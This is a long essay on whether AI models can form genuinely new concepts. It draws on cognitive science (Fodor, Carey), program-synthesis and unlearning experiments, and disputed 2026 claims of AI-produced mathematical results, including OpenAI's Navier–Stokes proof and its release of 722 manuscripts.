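Demski partly agreed with this. He accepted that models had mostly copied the concept of a chair from people. He had also found that they could discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, about as well as an interactive textbook, but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unfamiliar way. These were models from mid-2025 or earlier, and he had not tried this with ones that reason step by step. But he thought models were a little creative, and gave several reasons to expect more creativity.

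A system can discover a lot by combining what people already know. The deductive closure of human knowledge is everything that follows from that knowledge by reasoning. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some articles reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome have unusually viscous blood. The second group of articles didn't cite the first. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A system that could make such connections in every field would outdo any human expert on many questions, and Demski thought it could speed up AI research enough to be dangerous.

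Swanson's discovery was valuable, but it didn't require a new concept, since fish oil, viscosity and the syndrome were all familiar. So this reply mainly challenges the first premise, that an AI must form concepts to be transformative, and gives no reason to think that models form them.

Demski's other proposal, the inductive closure, comes closer. It adds everything someone could infer from patterns in the available facts. He pointed to experiments by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who trained models on scattered pieces of evidence. In one, the training data contained only inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, and the model could sometimes write the function's code. In another, the data gave the distances from an unnamed city to known ones, and the model could say that the city was Paris.

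Benson-Tilsen replied that this shows a model attaching a label to something it already has. That seems right about the city, because the model had plenty of information about Paris before the experiment and only had to recognise it from the distances. It is less clear whether the reply is right about the function. A model that has learned from millions of programs has all the parts it needs but may never have seen them in that arrangement, so the answer depends on whether combining old parts in a new way counts as forming a concept.

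Demski also brought up the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on about as much language as a person encounters growing up. With some changes to the architecture and repeated passes over the data, the models roughly matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen asked what the point was, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered that he used to think transformers needed so much data because they could not represent human concepts and had to memorise many cases where a person would use one generalisation. If that were true, the challenge should have failed.

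This is a fair point against the strongest claims about data, but the gap between what people read and what models are trained on is still very large. Benson-Tilsen suggested training a model on ten times as much text as a well-read person has read by the age of 40. Someone who reads 50 books a year from the age of 10 to 40, at 80,000 words each, reads 120 million words, and ten times that is 1.2 billion. Developers train large models on trillions. He doubted that a model trained on the smaller amount could match current ones. More importantly, a model could learn existing concepts from very little text and still be copying them, so efficiency with data is only indirect evidence about originary thinking. Benson-Tilsen has said elsewhere that he doesn't rely heavily on this evidence.

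Demski's strongest reply concerns reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. A model trained only to predict text can't be expected to do much better than the people who wrote it, and one trained on people's ratings is limited by how well they can tell good answers from bad. Training with a proof checker avoids both limits. Demski expected that a model trained to prove harder and harder theorems would at some point need to invent abstractions as it reasoned in order to get any further.

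Benson-Tilsen thought training lacked an incentive for concept formation, and this provides one. But the reward depends on the final proof. Training strengthens whatever produced a new definition if the definition makes a proof possible within one attempt, but not if it would have become useful only after fifty other theorems. Benson-Tilsen has accepted that models may come to form some concepts in a limited way, where feedback is quick. He would still be surprised if they produced large numbers of concepts as useful and interesting as those people produce.

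Neither Demski nor Benson-Tilsen described a mechanism for forming a concept. Demski thought the model would pick one up through more of the same training, and Benson-Tilsen said he didn't clearly know what the missing ideas were. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for decades about whether such a mechanism could exist and what it could be.

### Fodor's paradox

Jerry Fodor, whose causal theory of content ran into trouble over crumpled paper and cats, argued that nobody can learn a basic concept. Suppose an experimenter shows someone cards and says which of them are "flurgs". She guesses that flurgs are red circles, checks this against more cards and finds that she was right. She has learned what "flurg" means, but only because she could already think about redness and circles. Fodor thought that learning a concept always has to work like this:

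1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about what falls under it and to confirm the hypothesis with evidence.
2. To form the hypothesis, the learner has to represent the things that fall under the concept.
3. If the concept is primitive, meaning that it isn't built out of simpler ones, she can represent those things as such only by using the concept itself.
4. So she can't learn a primitive concept, because she would need to have it already.

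How much the argument implies depends on how many concepts are primitive. Attempts to define ordinary words in simpler terms have mostly failed, and Fodor concluded that nearly all the concepts we express with single words are primitive. Carey reports that, at least at one time, Fodor held that all of these are innate, which would include the concept of a carburettor. He allowed that experience might be needed to trigger a concept, as warmth makes an egg hatch, but he did not count that as learning.

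If Fodor is right, a toddler doesn't form the concept of a chair any more than a model does. She is born with it, and encountering chairs only activates it. Few people accept this conclusion, but it is harder to say which step of the argument is wrong. Many of his opponents reject the first step and think that learners can acquire a concept without testing hypotheses.

### Carey's bootstrapping

Carey describes such a process and calls it Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A learner starts with a set of symbols that have hardly any meaning apart from their relations to one another. The learner treats them as placeholders and gives them meaning by matching their structure with things she can already represent.

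Her main example is counting. American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" soon after their second birthday, but at first the words mean little more to them than "a, b, c, d". They first work out what "one" means, and take every other number word to mean something like "some". Seven to nine months later they work out "two", and then "three" and "four". They understand how counting represents number only about a year and a half to two years after they begin to recite the list. Children who succeed at one test of this understanding also succeed at the others, which suggests that the change is quite general.

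According to Carey, the child doesn't start with concepts of the whole numbers. She can keep track of three or four individual things at once, but her sense of larger amounts is too rough to distinguish 10 from 11. She also has grammatical distinctions, such as the one between "a dog" and "some dogs". None of these can represent exactly 10 or any larger number. But once she has learned the first few number words, she can notice that moving one word along the counting list goes with adding one thing to a group. She then makes an inductive leap and takes this to hold for the whole list.

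A defender of Fodor will ask how the child can make that leap. To suppose that the next word always means one more, she has to represent "one more", which looks like the idea she was meant to acquire. Carey answers that the information was already present in how the child's mind handles small groups, for instance when she compares them by pairing off their members. It wasn't yet an idea that she could combine with others or apply to a group of 50. Bootstrapping makes it explicit. This is plausible, but Carey thereby concedes something to Fodor, since the new concept depends on abilities with related content. So the dispute is partly about how much a mind must already contain before we say that it has the concept.

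Carey's account also raises a difficulty for the contrast between originary and copied ideas. A child learning to count is taught the list of number words by adults, but she has to work out its meaning herself, which takes more than a year. So one concept can be partly supplied and partly originary. The same is true in science lessons. A pupil can repeat that density is weight divided by volume while she still has a single muddled idea of heaviness, on which a small piece of polystyrene weighs nothing. One curriculum Carey describes addresses this by having pupils notice that 50 grains of rice have a measurable weight, which would be impossible if each grain weighed nothing. They also work with boxes of dots, where the number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the dots per box for density.

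Scientists have to invent their own placeholders. Kepler thought the sun gave off something that moved the planets, and he coined the term *vis motrix*, or "moving force", for it. Over years, he gave the term more meaning by comparing the force with light and magnetism. Newton's concept of gravity descends from Kepler's, but Newton used the sun's pull to explain why planets curve away from a straight line, rather than why they move at all. Carey thinks that children and scientists give meaning to their placeholders in much the same way, but that they differ importantly in where they get them. A similar difference matters to Benson-Tilsen.

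### Naming what recurs

Bootstrapping is a description of what people do, and it would be hard to turn into a program. Library learning is a simpler idea that already runs on computers. Suppose a taxi firm stores its routes as lists of turns, and ten of the routes contain the same five turns, which lead from the station to the ring road. Written out each time, they take up 50 symbols. The firm could instead give the five turns a name, R. Storing the name and its definition takes 6 symbols, and using it in ten routes takes 10 more, so the total is 16. More generally, a fragment of L symbols that occurs n times takes up

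nL symbols if written out, and L + 1 + n if named

so the name saves space when (n − 1)(L − 1) is greater than 2. Five turns are worth naming if they occur even twice, but two turns only if they occur at least four times.

DreamCoder, a system that Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, does this with computer programs. It starts with a set of problems and a small programming language, and searches for programs that solve some of the problems. It then looks for fragments that the solutions share, including ones that appear only when it rewrites a program in an equivalent form. If naming a fragment makes the whole collection shorter, the system adds it to the language as a new function and returns to the problems it couldn't solve. It can build new functions from earlier ones. Starting from arithmetic and some operations on lists, DreamCoder built functions for working with vectors,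 and used those to build a general form for inverse-square laws, which fits both gravity and the force between electric charges.

R makes some routes much easier to find, even though Fodor could rightly say that it is only an abbreviation and that the firm could already describe every route it can describe now. Suppose the firm needs a route of 17 turns, made up of three uses of R and two other turns. With four possible turns at each step, there are about 17 billion sequences of that length (4¹⁷). With R as a fifth option, the route is only five symbols long, and there are 3,125 possible sequences (5⁵). A person with a pencil could try all of these in an afternoon or two, whereas a blind search without R would be hopeless. A concept can therefore greatly help a mind with limited time, even if it adds nothing to what that mind could in principle express.

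However, library learning leaves out several parts of forming a concept. People supply DreamCoder's starting language and problems, so they have already decided which differences matter. DreamCoder also selects fragments because they recur in solutions it has already found, whereas Kepler kept the term *vis motrix*, which didn't shorten anything, because he expected it to prove useful later. Finally, naming fragments adds to a vocabulary without correcting the concepts already in it. A pupil who can't yet tell weight from density has no recurring combination of ideas to label "density", because the ideas she would combine are themselves confused.

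### Is creativity just recombination?

The new function R is made entirely of old turns, and some people think all new ideas are likewise combinations of old ones. One of them told Benson-Tilsen that intelligence is mostly combining concepts. On this view, very clever people are faster, have a better stock of concepts, and search more efficiently for relevant combinations. On the same view, current models already have the basic tools and mainly need to get better at noticing when their thinking is going badly and at sticking to a plan.

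Producing combinations is easy. Benson-Tilsen gives the example of a short program that prints definitions of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q". With a list of 1,000 properties, it would print nearly a million definitions, and some of them would probably be new and useful. Nobody would say the program had formed those concepts, because it has no way to distinguish the useful ones from the rest.

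So a defender of the recombination view has to explain new concepts almost entirely by efficient search, which brings the two sides closer than they sound. Benson-Tilsen could agree that every new concept is a combination of old ones, and say that the missing algorithms are the ones that find the right combination. The two sides would still disagree about how much models lack. Benson-Tilsen also objects to drawing conclusions from very clever people. Nearly every child comes to understand the world from very little, so almost everyone has whatever makes this possible, and we may learn little about it from the differences between a genius and other people.

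The philosopher Margaret Boden drew a finer distinction, between three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, and exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within an existing style or set of rules. Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, so that people can think what was previously inconceivable. Franceschelli and Musolesi argue in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that agents built on language models can manage combination and exploration but not transformation. They count even GPT-5.2's derivation of a new formula in theoretical physics as exploration, because the model found a pattern in simpler cases and generalised it.

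Their main reason is that such an agent chooses every step, including the design of any new tool, by sampling from a probability model of human language. This reason is weaker than it looks, because Newton's *Principia* is also a sequence of words, and nothing about sampling prevents a model from giving a high probability to words that state a new idea. Inferring that a model can't do this because it learned by predicting human text is close to the redescription fallacy. Franceschelli and Musolesi make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern. This exception could be large, since developers now train their most advanced models heavily on checkable tasks. Franceschelli and Musolesi also admit that nobody has a good general test for transformation, because designing a problem that requires a new dimension of thought is a highly creative task.

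### What training on text might form

A model's pretraining resembles library learning in that both favor compression. The penalty for each token is, apart from a change of units, the number of bits a system using the model's probabilities would need to store it, so better prediction means a shorter description of the text. Because a network has a limited number of weights, it also does better if it can use one internal feature in many contexts than if it stores each case separately.

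There is good evidence that training can produce such features without anyone supplying them. *Learning concepts is dirty work* discusses grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. A standard case is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7. In a 2023 study, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned this and described three phases: memorisation, the formation of a circuit that solves the problem in general, and a clean-up that removes the memorised answers. The finished circuit represents numbers as rotations around a circle. The training data consisted only of sums, so the network can't have copied the idea of a rotation from anyone.

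By Benson-Tilsen's definition this looks originary, though not new. The same could be said of the network that learned to represent an Othello board from lists of moves. Both results count against the claim that gradient descent can only copy. But the networks formed these representations over many thousands of training steps, and each used its representation for one narrow task, whereas the girl with the buttons could go on to wonder whether the awkward numbers ever run out.

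It is much harder to tell what happens in a model trained on ordinary text. The text already contains the word "chair" in millions of sentences written by people who have the concept, and the easiest way to predict those sentences is to learn how people use the word. In Carey's terms, the text gives a model an enormous set of placeholders and their relations to one another. A child gives her number words meaning by matching them with groups of things she can see. A text-only model can't do that, but it might match one part of the text with another, such as the order of the number words with stories in which someone has two cats and gets a third. Or it might learn only the relations among the words. *Learning concepts is dirty work* points out that children can't use language to fake understanding the way an insufficiently trained model can, so a child's lack of a concept is easier to see.

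It is also unclear whether the trained model or the training process forms the concepts. Benson-Tilsen thinks that a trained model has only a tiny amount of the flexible intelligence that forming concepts requires, and that the whole system, including the training process, has somewhat more. Training may form a concept over months, but the weights stay the same once all training is finished. A finished model can still define a new term while it reasons and use it for the rest of the problem, which is more like what the taxi firm does with R. The term is lost at the end of the session unless a program saves it or developers train the model on the transcript. The girl, by contrast, remembers her concept of awkward numbers without anyone's help, and still has it when the teacher introduces the word "prime".

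## Evidence on whether models form new concepts

In 2023 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested a test of whether a language model can form a concept for itself. Developers would remove everything about angular momentum from the training text but leave in momentum and rotation. They would then give the trained model some examples and time to think, and see whether it could answer questions about angular momentum. He contrasted this with a category like "red and smaller than a microwave", which a model could probably learn from two lists of objects. Even if that category were new to the model, it wouldn't be a new idea in the way angular momentum once was.

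### What else would have to go

When a stone circles on a string, its angular momentum is its mass times its speed times its distance from the centre. If the stone is moving at 2 metres per second, one metre from the centre, and someone pulls the string in to half a metre, the stone speeds up to 4 metres per second and its angular momentum stays the same. Skaters spin faster when they draw in their arms for the same reason.

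A commenter later predicted that a reasoning model could pass the test, because it would notice the same expression coming up in one problem after another. Benson-Tilsen replied that he wouldn't be very surprised by that, and that his example had been underspecified and confused. He hadn't decided which related ideas the developers should remove as well. Physicists usually write angular momentum as

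L = r × p

where r is the object's position relative to the centre, p is its momentum, and × is the cross product, an operation that combines two vectors into a third at right angles to both. A model that already had the cross product would only need to try it on two familiar quantities. But people worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone set out the cross product explicitly. For motion in a plane they could manage with

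L = m(xw − yu)

where x and y give the position, and u and w are the speeds in those two directions.

Kepler's work on the planets raises the same difficulty. He found that a line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The area swept out each second is the planet's angular momentum divided by twice its mass, so a model that had read about Kepler would have part of the concept under another name. Developers would also have to decide what to do about later ideas whose definitions use angular momentum. Benson-Tilsen came to think that the history of most concepts is spread over so many other ideas that nobody can cut the concept out cleanly.

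His remaining criterion is one that doesn't require removing anything. He would think that dangerous AI was much closer if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needed them. Since he now finds it plausible that models will form some partial concepts, one or two examples wouldn't refute him. Another commenter took his argument to predict that no model would produce a new concept that a research field widely adopted within three years of the discussion (by 2026). He roughly agreed, apart from marginal cases where a model had helped a little.

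Applying the criterion to a particular result requires finding out whether the model introduced a concept or combined existing ones, and whether other people have since used it. It also matters whether the model or an automatic checker picked out the good idea, and who framed the problem, because a well-chosen question can contain most of the idea.

### Models that stop at 1930

A cutoff date settles what to remove from the training data, because it excludes the concept along with everything people thought of later. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights that they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model with a cutoff of 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with the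 helicopter, xerography and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but don't report running any.

The closest they came was to teach the model a little programming. They put a few programs written in Python, a modern programming language, into its prompt and asked for new ones, counting a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The model did far worse than models trained on web text, although larger versions did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the model was shown a program that shifts each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it changed a plus sign to a minus to produce the program that shifts them back.

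Levine and colleagues think this suggests the model understands inverse functions. It may, but people knew about inverse operations long before 1931, so the model was applying an old idea in an unfamiliar notation. The experiment also supplied the notation, so it tested whether a model could learn a new system from examples, not whether it could invent one.

Invention would be hard to test with this model because later knowledge has leaked into it. It has some information about the Second World War and the division of Germany, apparently from documents with wrong dates or modern introductions. A single leaked article on relativity could ruin Hassabis's test. Levine and colleagues also used two Claude models to turn it into a conversational partner, and they acknowledge that this affected its behaviour. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a careful check for leakage in models of this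 kind, using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Such a check is necessary for a test of invention, but it only measures whether models can recall events they shouldn't know about.

A failure to discover relativity would show little at this stage, because the model learns from old books transcribed by scanning software that makes many mistakes. In one comparison, training on such text gave only 30% of the performance of training on careful human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. A success would be impressive if researchers could rule out leakage, but they would also have to check what the prompt contained. Pavel Panchekha points out that no scientist of the time could have written a prompt that led to discoveries like calculus or special relativity. Someone who asks a 1911 model whether gravity might be the curvature of space and time has already supplied the idea that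 took Einstein years to reach.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, predicts that models would fail this kind of test. He argues that they are good at finding patterns and getting better at proof, but have no mechanism for abduction, the step from observations to a new hypothesis that explains them. He uses general relativity as his example because Einstein had very little data to find patterns in. No experiment has yet tested this prediction.

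### Making a model forget

Retraining a large model without one idea would cost too much, so some researchers try to remove the idea from a finished model, which they call unlearning. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes removing a scientific result together with its "forget-closure", which includes supporting lemmas, paraphrases and chains of facts that lead to it, and then testing whether the model can derive the result again from permitted axioms and tools. The proposal is clearer than the angular momentum test about what to remove. But the axioms also lead to the result, so someone still has to decide how long a chain must be before its parts can stay.

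Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran the closest experiment so far in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026). They chose 20 well-known algorithms, such as Dijkstra's, which finds the shortest route through a network. For each one, they trained a model to stop revealing the algorithm when asked about it, while keeping its other abilities. They then gave the model a programming problem it could solve quickly enough only with that algorithm or an equally fast one. The model could run code, and a second copy of it commented on failed attempts.

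Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three levels of help. This table gives each model's average success rate and, in brackets, how many of the 20 algorithms it recovered at least once.

| Help in the prompt | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% (6) | 30.1% (10) | 35.2% (11) |
| A general hint | 13.3% (9) | 38.8% (13) | 40.5% (14) |
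| Step-by-step explanation | 46.6% (16) | 72.5% (20) | 73.2% (20) |

There were nine algorithms that none of the three models recovered without hints. Most, but not all, were among the harder ones. One of the nine is a method for finding who won more than half the votes in an election while remembering only one name and one number. The counter starts at zero. Whenever it is at zero, the person counting writes down the name on the next vote and sets the counter to one. Otherwise, she adds one if the vote matches the name and subtracts one if it doesn't. For the votes A, B, A, A, B, the counter goes 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, and the name at the end is A, the winner. A child could follow this method, yet no model came up with it in 384 attempts, so how easy an idea is to explain is a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

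Two of the models recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in more than half of their attempts, but these successes are harder to interpret because unlearning may have left traces of the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat the recovery rate as roughly an upper limit on what a model could invent. The limit isn't strict, because training rewarded the models for not revealing the algorithm, and a model might have learned to avoid one it could otherwise have worked out. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping the programming problems out of that training.

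They also ran a simpler test, without any unlearning, that only stopped a model from writing an algorithm's name. Success rates still fell by 19–39%. Someone who works out a method from scratch doesn't need its name, so the models were probably often remembering the answer.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would leave out part of what an inventor does. One prompt specified a shortest-path algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of points. This reveals that such an algorithm exists and how fast it is, and an automatic test then shows when the model has succeeded. Dijkstra had neither kind of help. All three models were small by current standards, so a frontier model might recover more of the list.

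Mishra, Sahu and colleagues take an easier approach in *AInstein*. They rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to find the solution. This makes the answer harder to retrieve, but it is still in the weights. A model that succeeds may have identified an old problem in new words, as another model identified Paris from its distances to other cities.

### Rediscovering homology

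In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026) took more direct control of what their system had been told by giving it only linear algebra and data about shapes. The system makes conjectures, tries to prove them, and uses the results to decide what to try next. They tested whether it could recover homology, a way of using algebra to describe features of a shape such as its holes.

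The story of homology begins with a pattern in solid shapes. In 1758 Leonhard Euler conjectured that if a solid has V corners, E edges and F faces, then

V − E + F = 2

A cube fits, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A picture frame doesn't, because it has a hole, and for a simple square one the sum is 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Over more than a century, mathematicians repaired the formula and in the process found a second way to calculate the same number:

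b₀ − b₁ + b₂

For an ordinary closed surface in one piece, b₀ and b₂ are both 1, and b₁ is twice the number of holes. So b₀ − b₁ + b₂ is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the picture frame. The system had to arrive at both definitions and connect them, and Aggarwal and colleagues report that it did.

This is better evidence of concept formation than anything from the vintage models, but the researchers had given the system a good start. They presented each shape as two tables, one listing which edges border each face and the other listing which points lie at the ends of each edge. Linear algebra has a standard measure called rank, which counts the independent rows of a table. If the ranks of the two tables are r₂ and r₁, then

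b₀ = V − r₁
b₁ = E − r₁ − r₂
b₂ = F − r₂

The ranks cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂, leaving V − E + F. Someone who has the tables and the idea of rank is therefore only a few steps from the result, while Euler had to begin with solids. Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their presentation of the data is somewhat modern, and they claim only a limited rediscovery. Their main evidence comes from removing parts of the system to see what each contributed, and it supports their view that interesting concepts emerge from the interaction between conjecture and proof. Abram Demski expected something similar from training on theorems.

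The experiment was possible because mathematicians already know that homology is interesting, so they could recognise it when the system produced it. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a completely new concept is interesting.

### New facts from old concepts

Models can also correctly predict results that nobody had reported when their training data ended. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to suggest chemical formulas for materials with particular properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a particular pattern of gene regulation. Some suggestions exactly matched results reported after the models' knowledge cutoffs.

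The number of such discoveries rose with the proportion of facts that appeared exactly once in the training data. If a naturalist has seen most of the species in her notebook only once, there are probably many others she hasn't seen at all. Similarly, a model trained on many one-off facts gives more probability to statements that weren't in its training data, and some of these turn out to be true.

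Many others turn out to be false. Suppose a fraction γ of the probability that a model gives to plausible new guesses belongs to true ones. Then

expected true guesses / expected false guesses = γ / (1 − γ)

With γ at one half, the model produces one falsehood for each discovery, and with γ at one tenth it produces nine. A scientist using the model would need a way to tell the discoveries from the falsehoods, and in these experiments the later data provided one. The researchers had also fixed the form of the answers in advance. A new formula for a crystal uses the existing concepts of element and ratio, so the experiments show that models can discover facts but don't show that they can form concepts.

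Results on open-ended research are less encouraging, at least for the systems tested by mid-2026. *InquiTree* (2026) describes a benchmark that turns 30 published papers into trees of research steps for AI agents to work through. The agents did worse on papers published after their knowledge cutoffs, which suggests that some of their apparent research skill came from training on the published results.

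### Navier–Stokes

People sometimes have to invent concepts to solve difficult problems. Aggarwal and colleagues mention the long search for a formula that would solve equations of any degree, which ended with a proof that no such formula exists. The proof needed new definitions, such as that of a group acting on an equation's solutions, and these may have mattered more than the theorem. A model's solution to a famous problem is therefore a good place to look for a new concept, though existing concepts may have been enough to solve it.

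Early claims of such solutions were unreliable. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the list of Erdős problems had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Models have since solved problems that really were open, but not always at a high rate. In a run with a fixed budget, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 open Erdős problems in a set from the research group Epoch AI.

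The most famous result came on 8 September 2026 from a system that OpenAI hasn't released. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announces a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down, in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

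People had framed this problem long before, so the system didn't have to find a good question. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI used 10,000 agents, and its researchers also helped by passing key ideas from one team of agents to another. Choosing which ideas to pass on requires a sense of which are promising, and that is a large part of what Benson-Tilsen thinks models lack.

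The origin of the main ideas is also disputed. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution followed a method similar to theirs, although an OpenAI mathematician said that it used neither their prompts nor their proofs. If he is right, the system independently arrived at a method that people were already developing. That could still be originary in Benson-Tilsen's sense, but it wouldn't be a new concept.

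Mathematicians have had trouble even establishing what the proof contains. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean version doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is probably true, but anyone looking for a new idea would have to search two long arguments.

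### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent with a single prompt produced nearly all of the results. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro.

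OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error in one proof had also affected two related papers. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to fix problems with their proofs, statements or citations. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the unformalised proofs will contain errors, perhaps serious ones.

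Other mathematicians disagree about the quality of the writing and the importance of the results. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than he might have expected. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era and was more impressive than the Navier–Stokes result. In these comments they discuss correctness, readability and significance, but none of them singles out a new definition that other mathematicians should adopt.

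The manuscripts may still contain a useful new construction, since readers can miss one when a proof is hard to read. Many of the manuscripts rely heavily on earlier work. Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか* cites a count in which 37 of them refer to the algebraic geometer Osamu Fujino, 120 times in all. Two others claim to settle the Haldane conjecture in physics, which Hal Tasaki has worked on for nearly 40 years. Papers by humans also cite earlier work, so this is only weak evidence that the model was combining existing ideas.

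The manuscripts may be more relevant to concept formation if the model posed some of the problems as well as solving them. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that they suspected it had. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of certain problems, because these were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company didn't release its prompts either. Sutherland thinks people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until others can repeat the work.

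Lean could have done some of the selecting, but not all of it, because it doesn't show whether a result is important. OpenAI also decided which results to publish. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help show how much of the success came from trying so many problems.

### Larger claims and other sciences

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, about the space a thin needle needs to turn around, from three dimensions to any number. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. If it holds up, it may be the best candidate for a new idea among all these results, because experts had expected no such method to exist. Both proofs are public, and mathematicians are still working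 out what they contain.

The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory rests on firm mathematical foundations. A committee of physicists checked the 1,147-page argument in private for a month, then released it in November. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit then wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that he saw little of the new thinking the problem needs. The committee had mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the stated claims. Woit also objected that OpenAI described one part as completing the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, even though that part leaves out the Higgs field. He had only looked through the material and has strongly criticized how OpenAI handled it, so his judgment of the ideas may not be final.

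Evidence from outside mathematics is thinner. Anthropic announced in September that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, but a group in Copenhagen disputes the credit. Even if Claude did most of the work, finding a new system in nature doesn't always require a new concept, since biologists may be able to describe it in terms they already have. In July, Kirgis and colleagues reported on two attempts by AI agents to research questions that human researchers had already investigated. Those researchers rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail, but they show what happens when knowledgeable people, rather than a proof checker, decide which results to accept.

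### Whether anyone uses the ideas

Mathematicians usually discover that a concept is good by using it on problems other than the one it came from. Terence Tao, in an unofficial transcript of his talk *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, distinguishes the explicit goal of proving a theorem from implicit goals such as developing techniques that help with other questions. People who achieve the explicit goal have tended to achieve the implicit ones too, so nobody had to state them. Tao warns that this may not hold for AI systems. A long proof that no one can learn from would settle a question but wouldn't give mathematicians a new way to think about the next one.

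By this standard, it is too early to judge the results from autumn 2026. Euler wrote down his formula in 1758, and Poincaré didn't prove the corrected version until 1895. But some evidence could come sooner. OpenAI's manuscripts are public, so mathematicians can look for definitions that appear in several unrelated groups of results but not in earlier papers. If the model produced nearly every result in a separate run, as OpenAI says, one run couldn't have copied such a definition from another. Finding the same definition in several runs would then suggest that the model can produce the idea whenever it is useful for a problem. Other people could also try using the definition in their own proofs.
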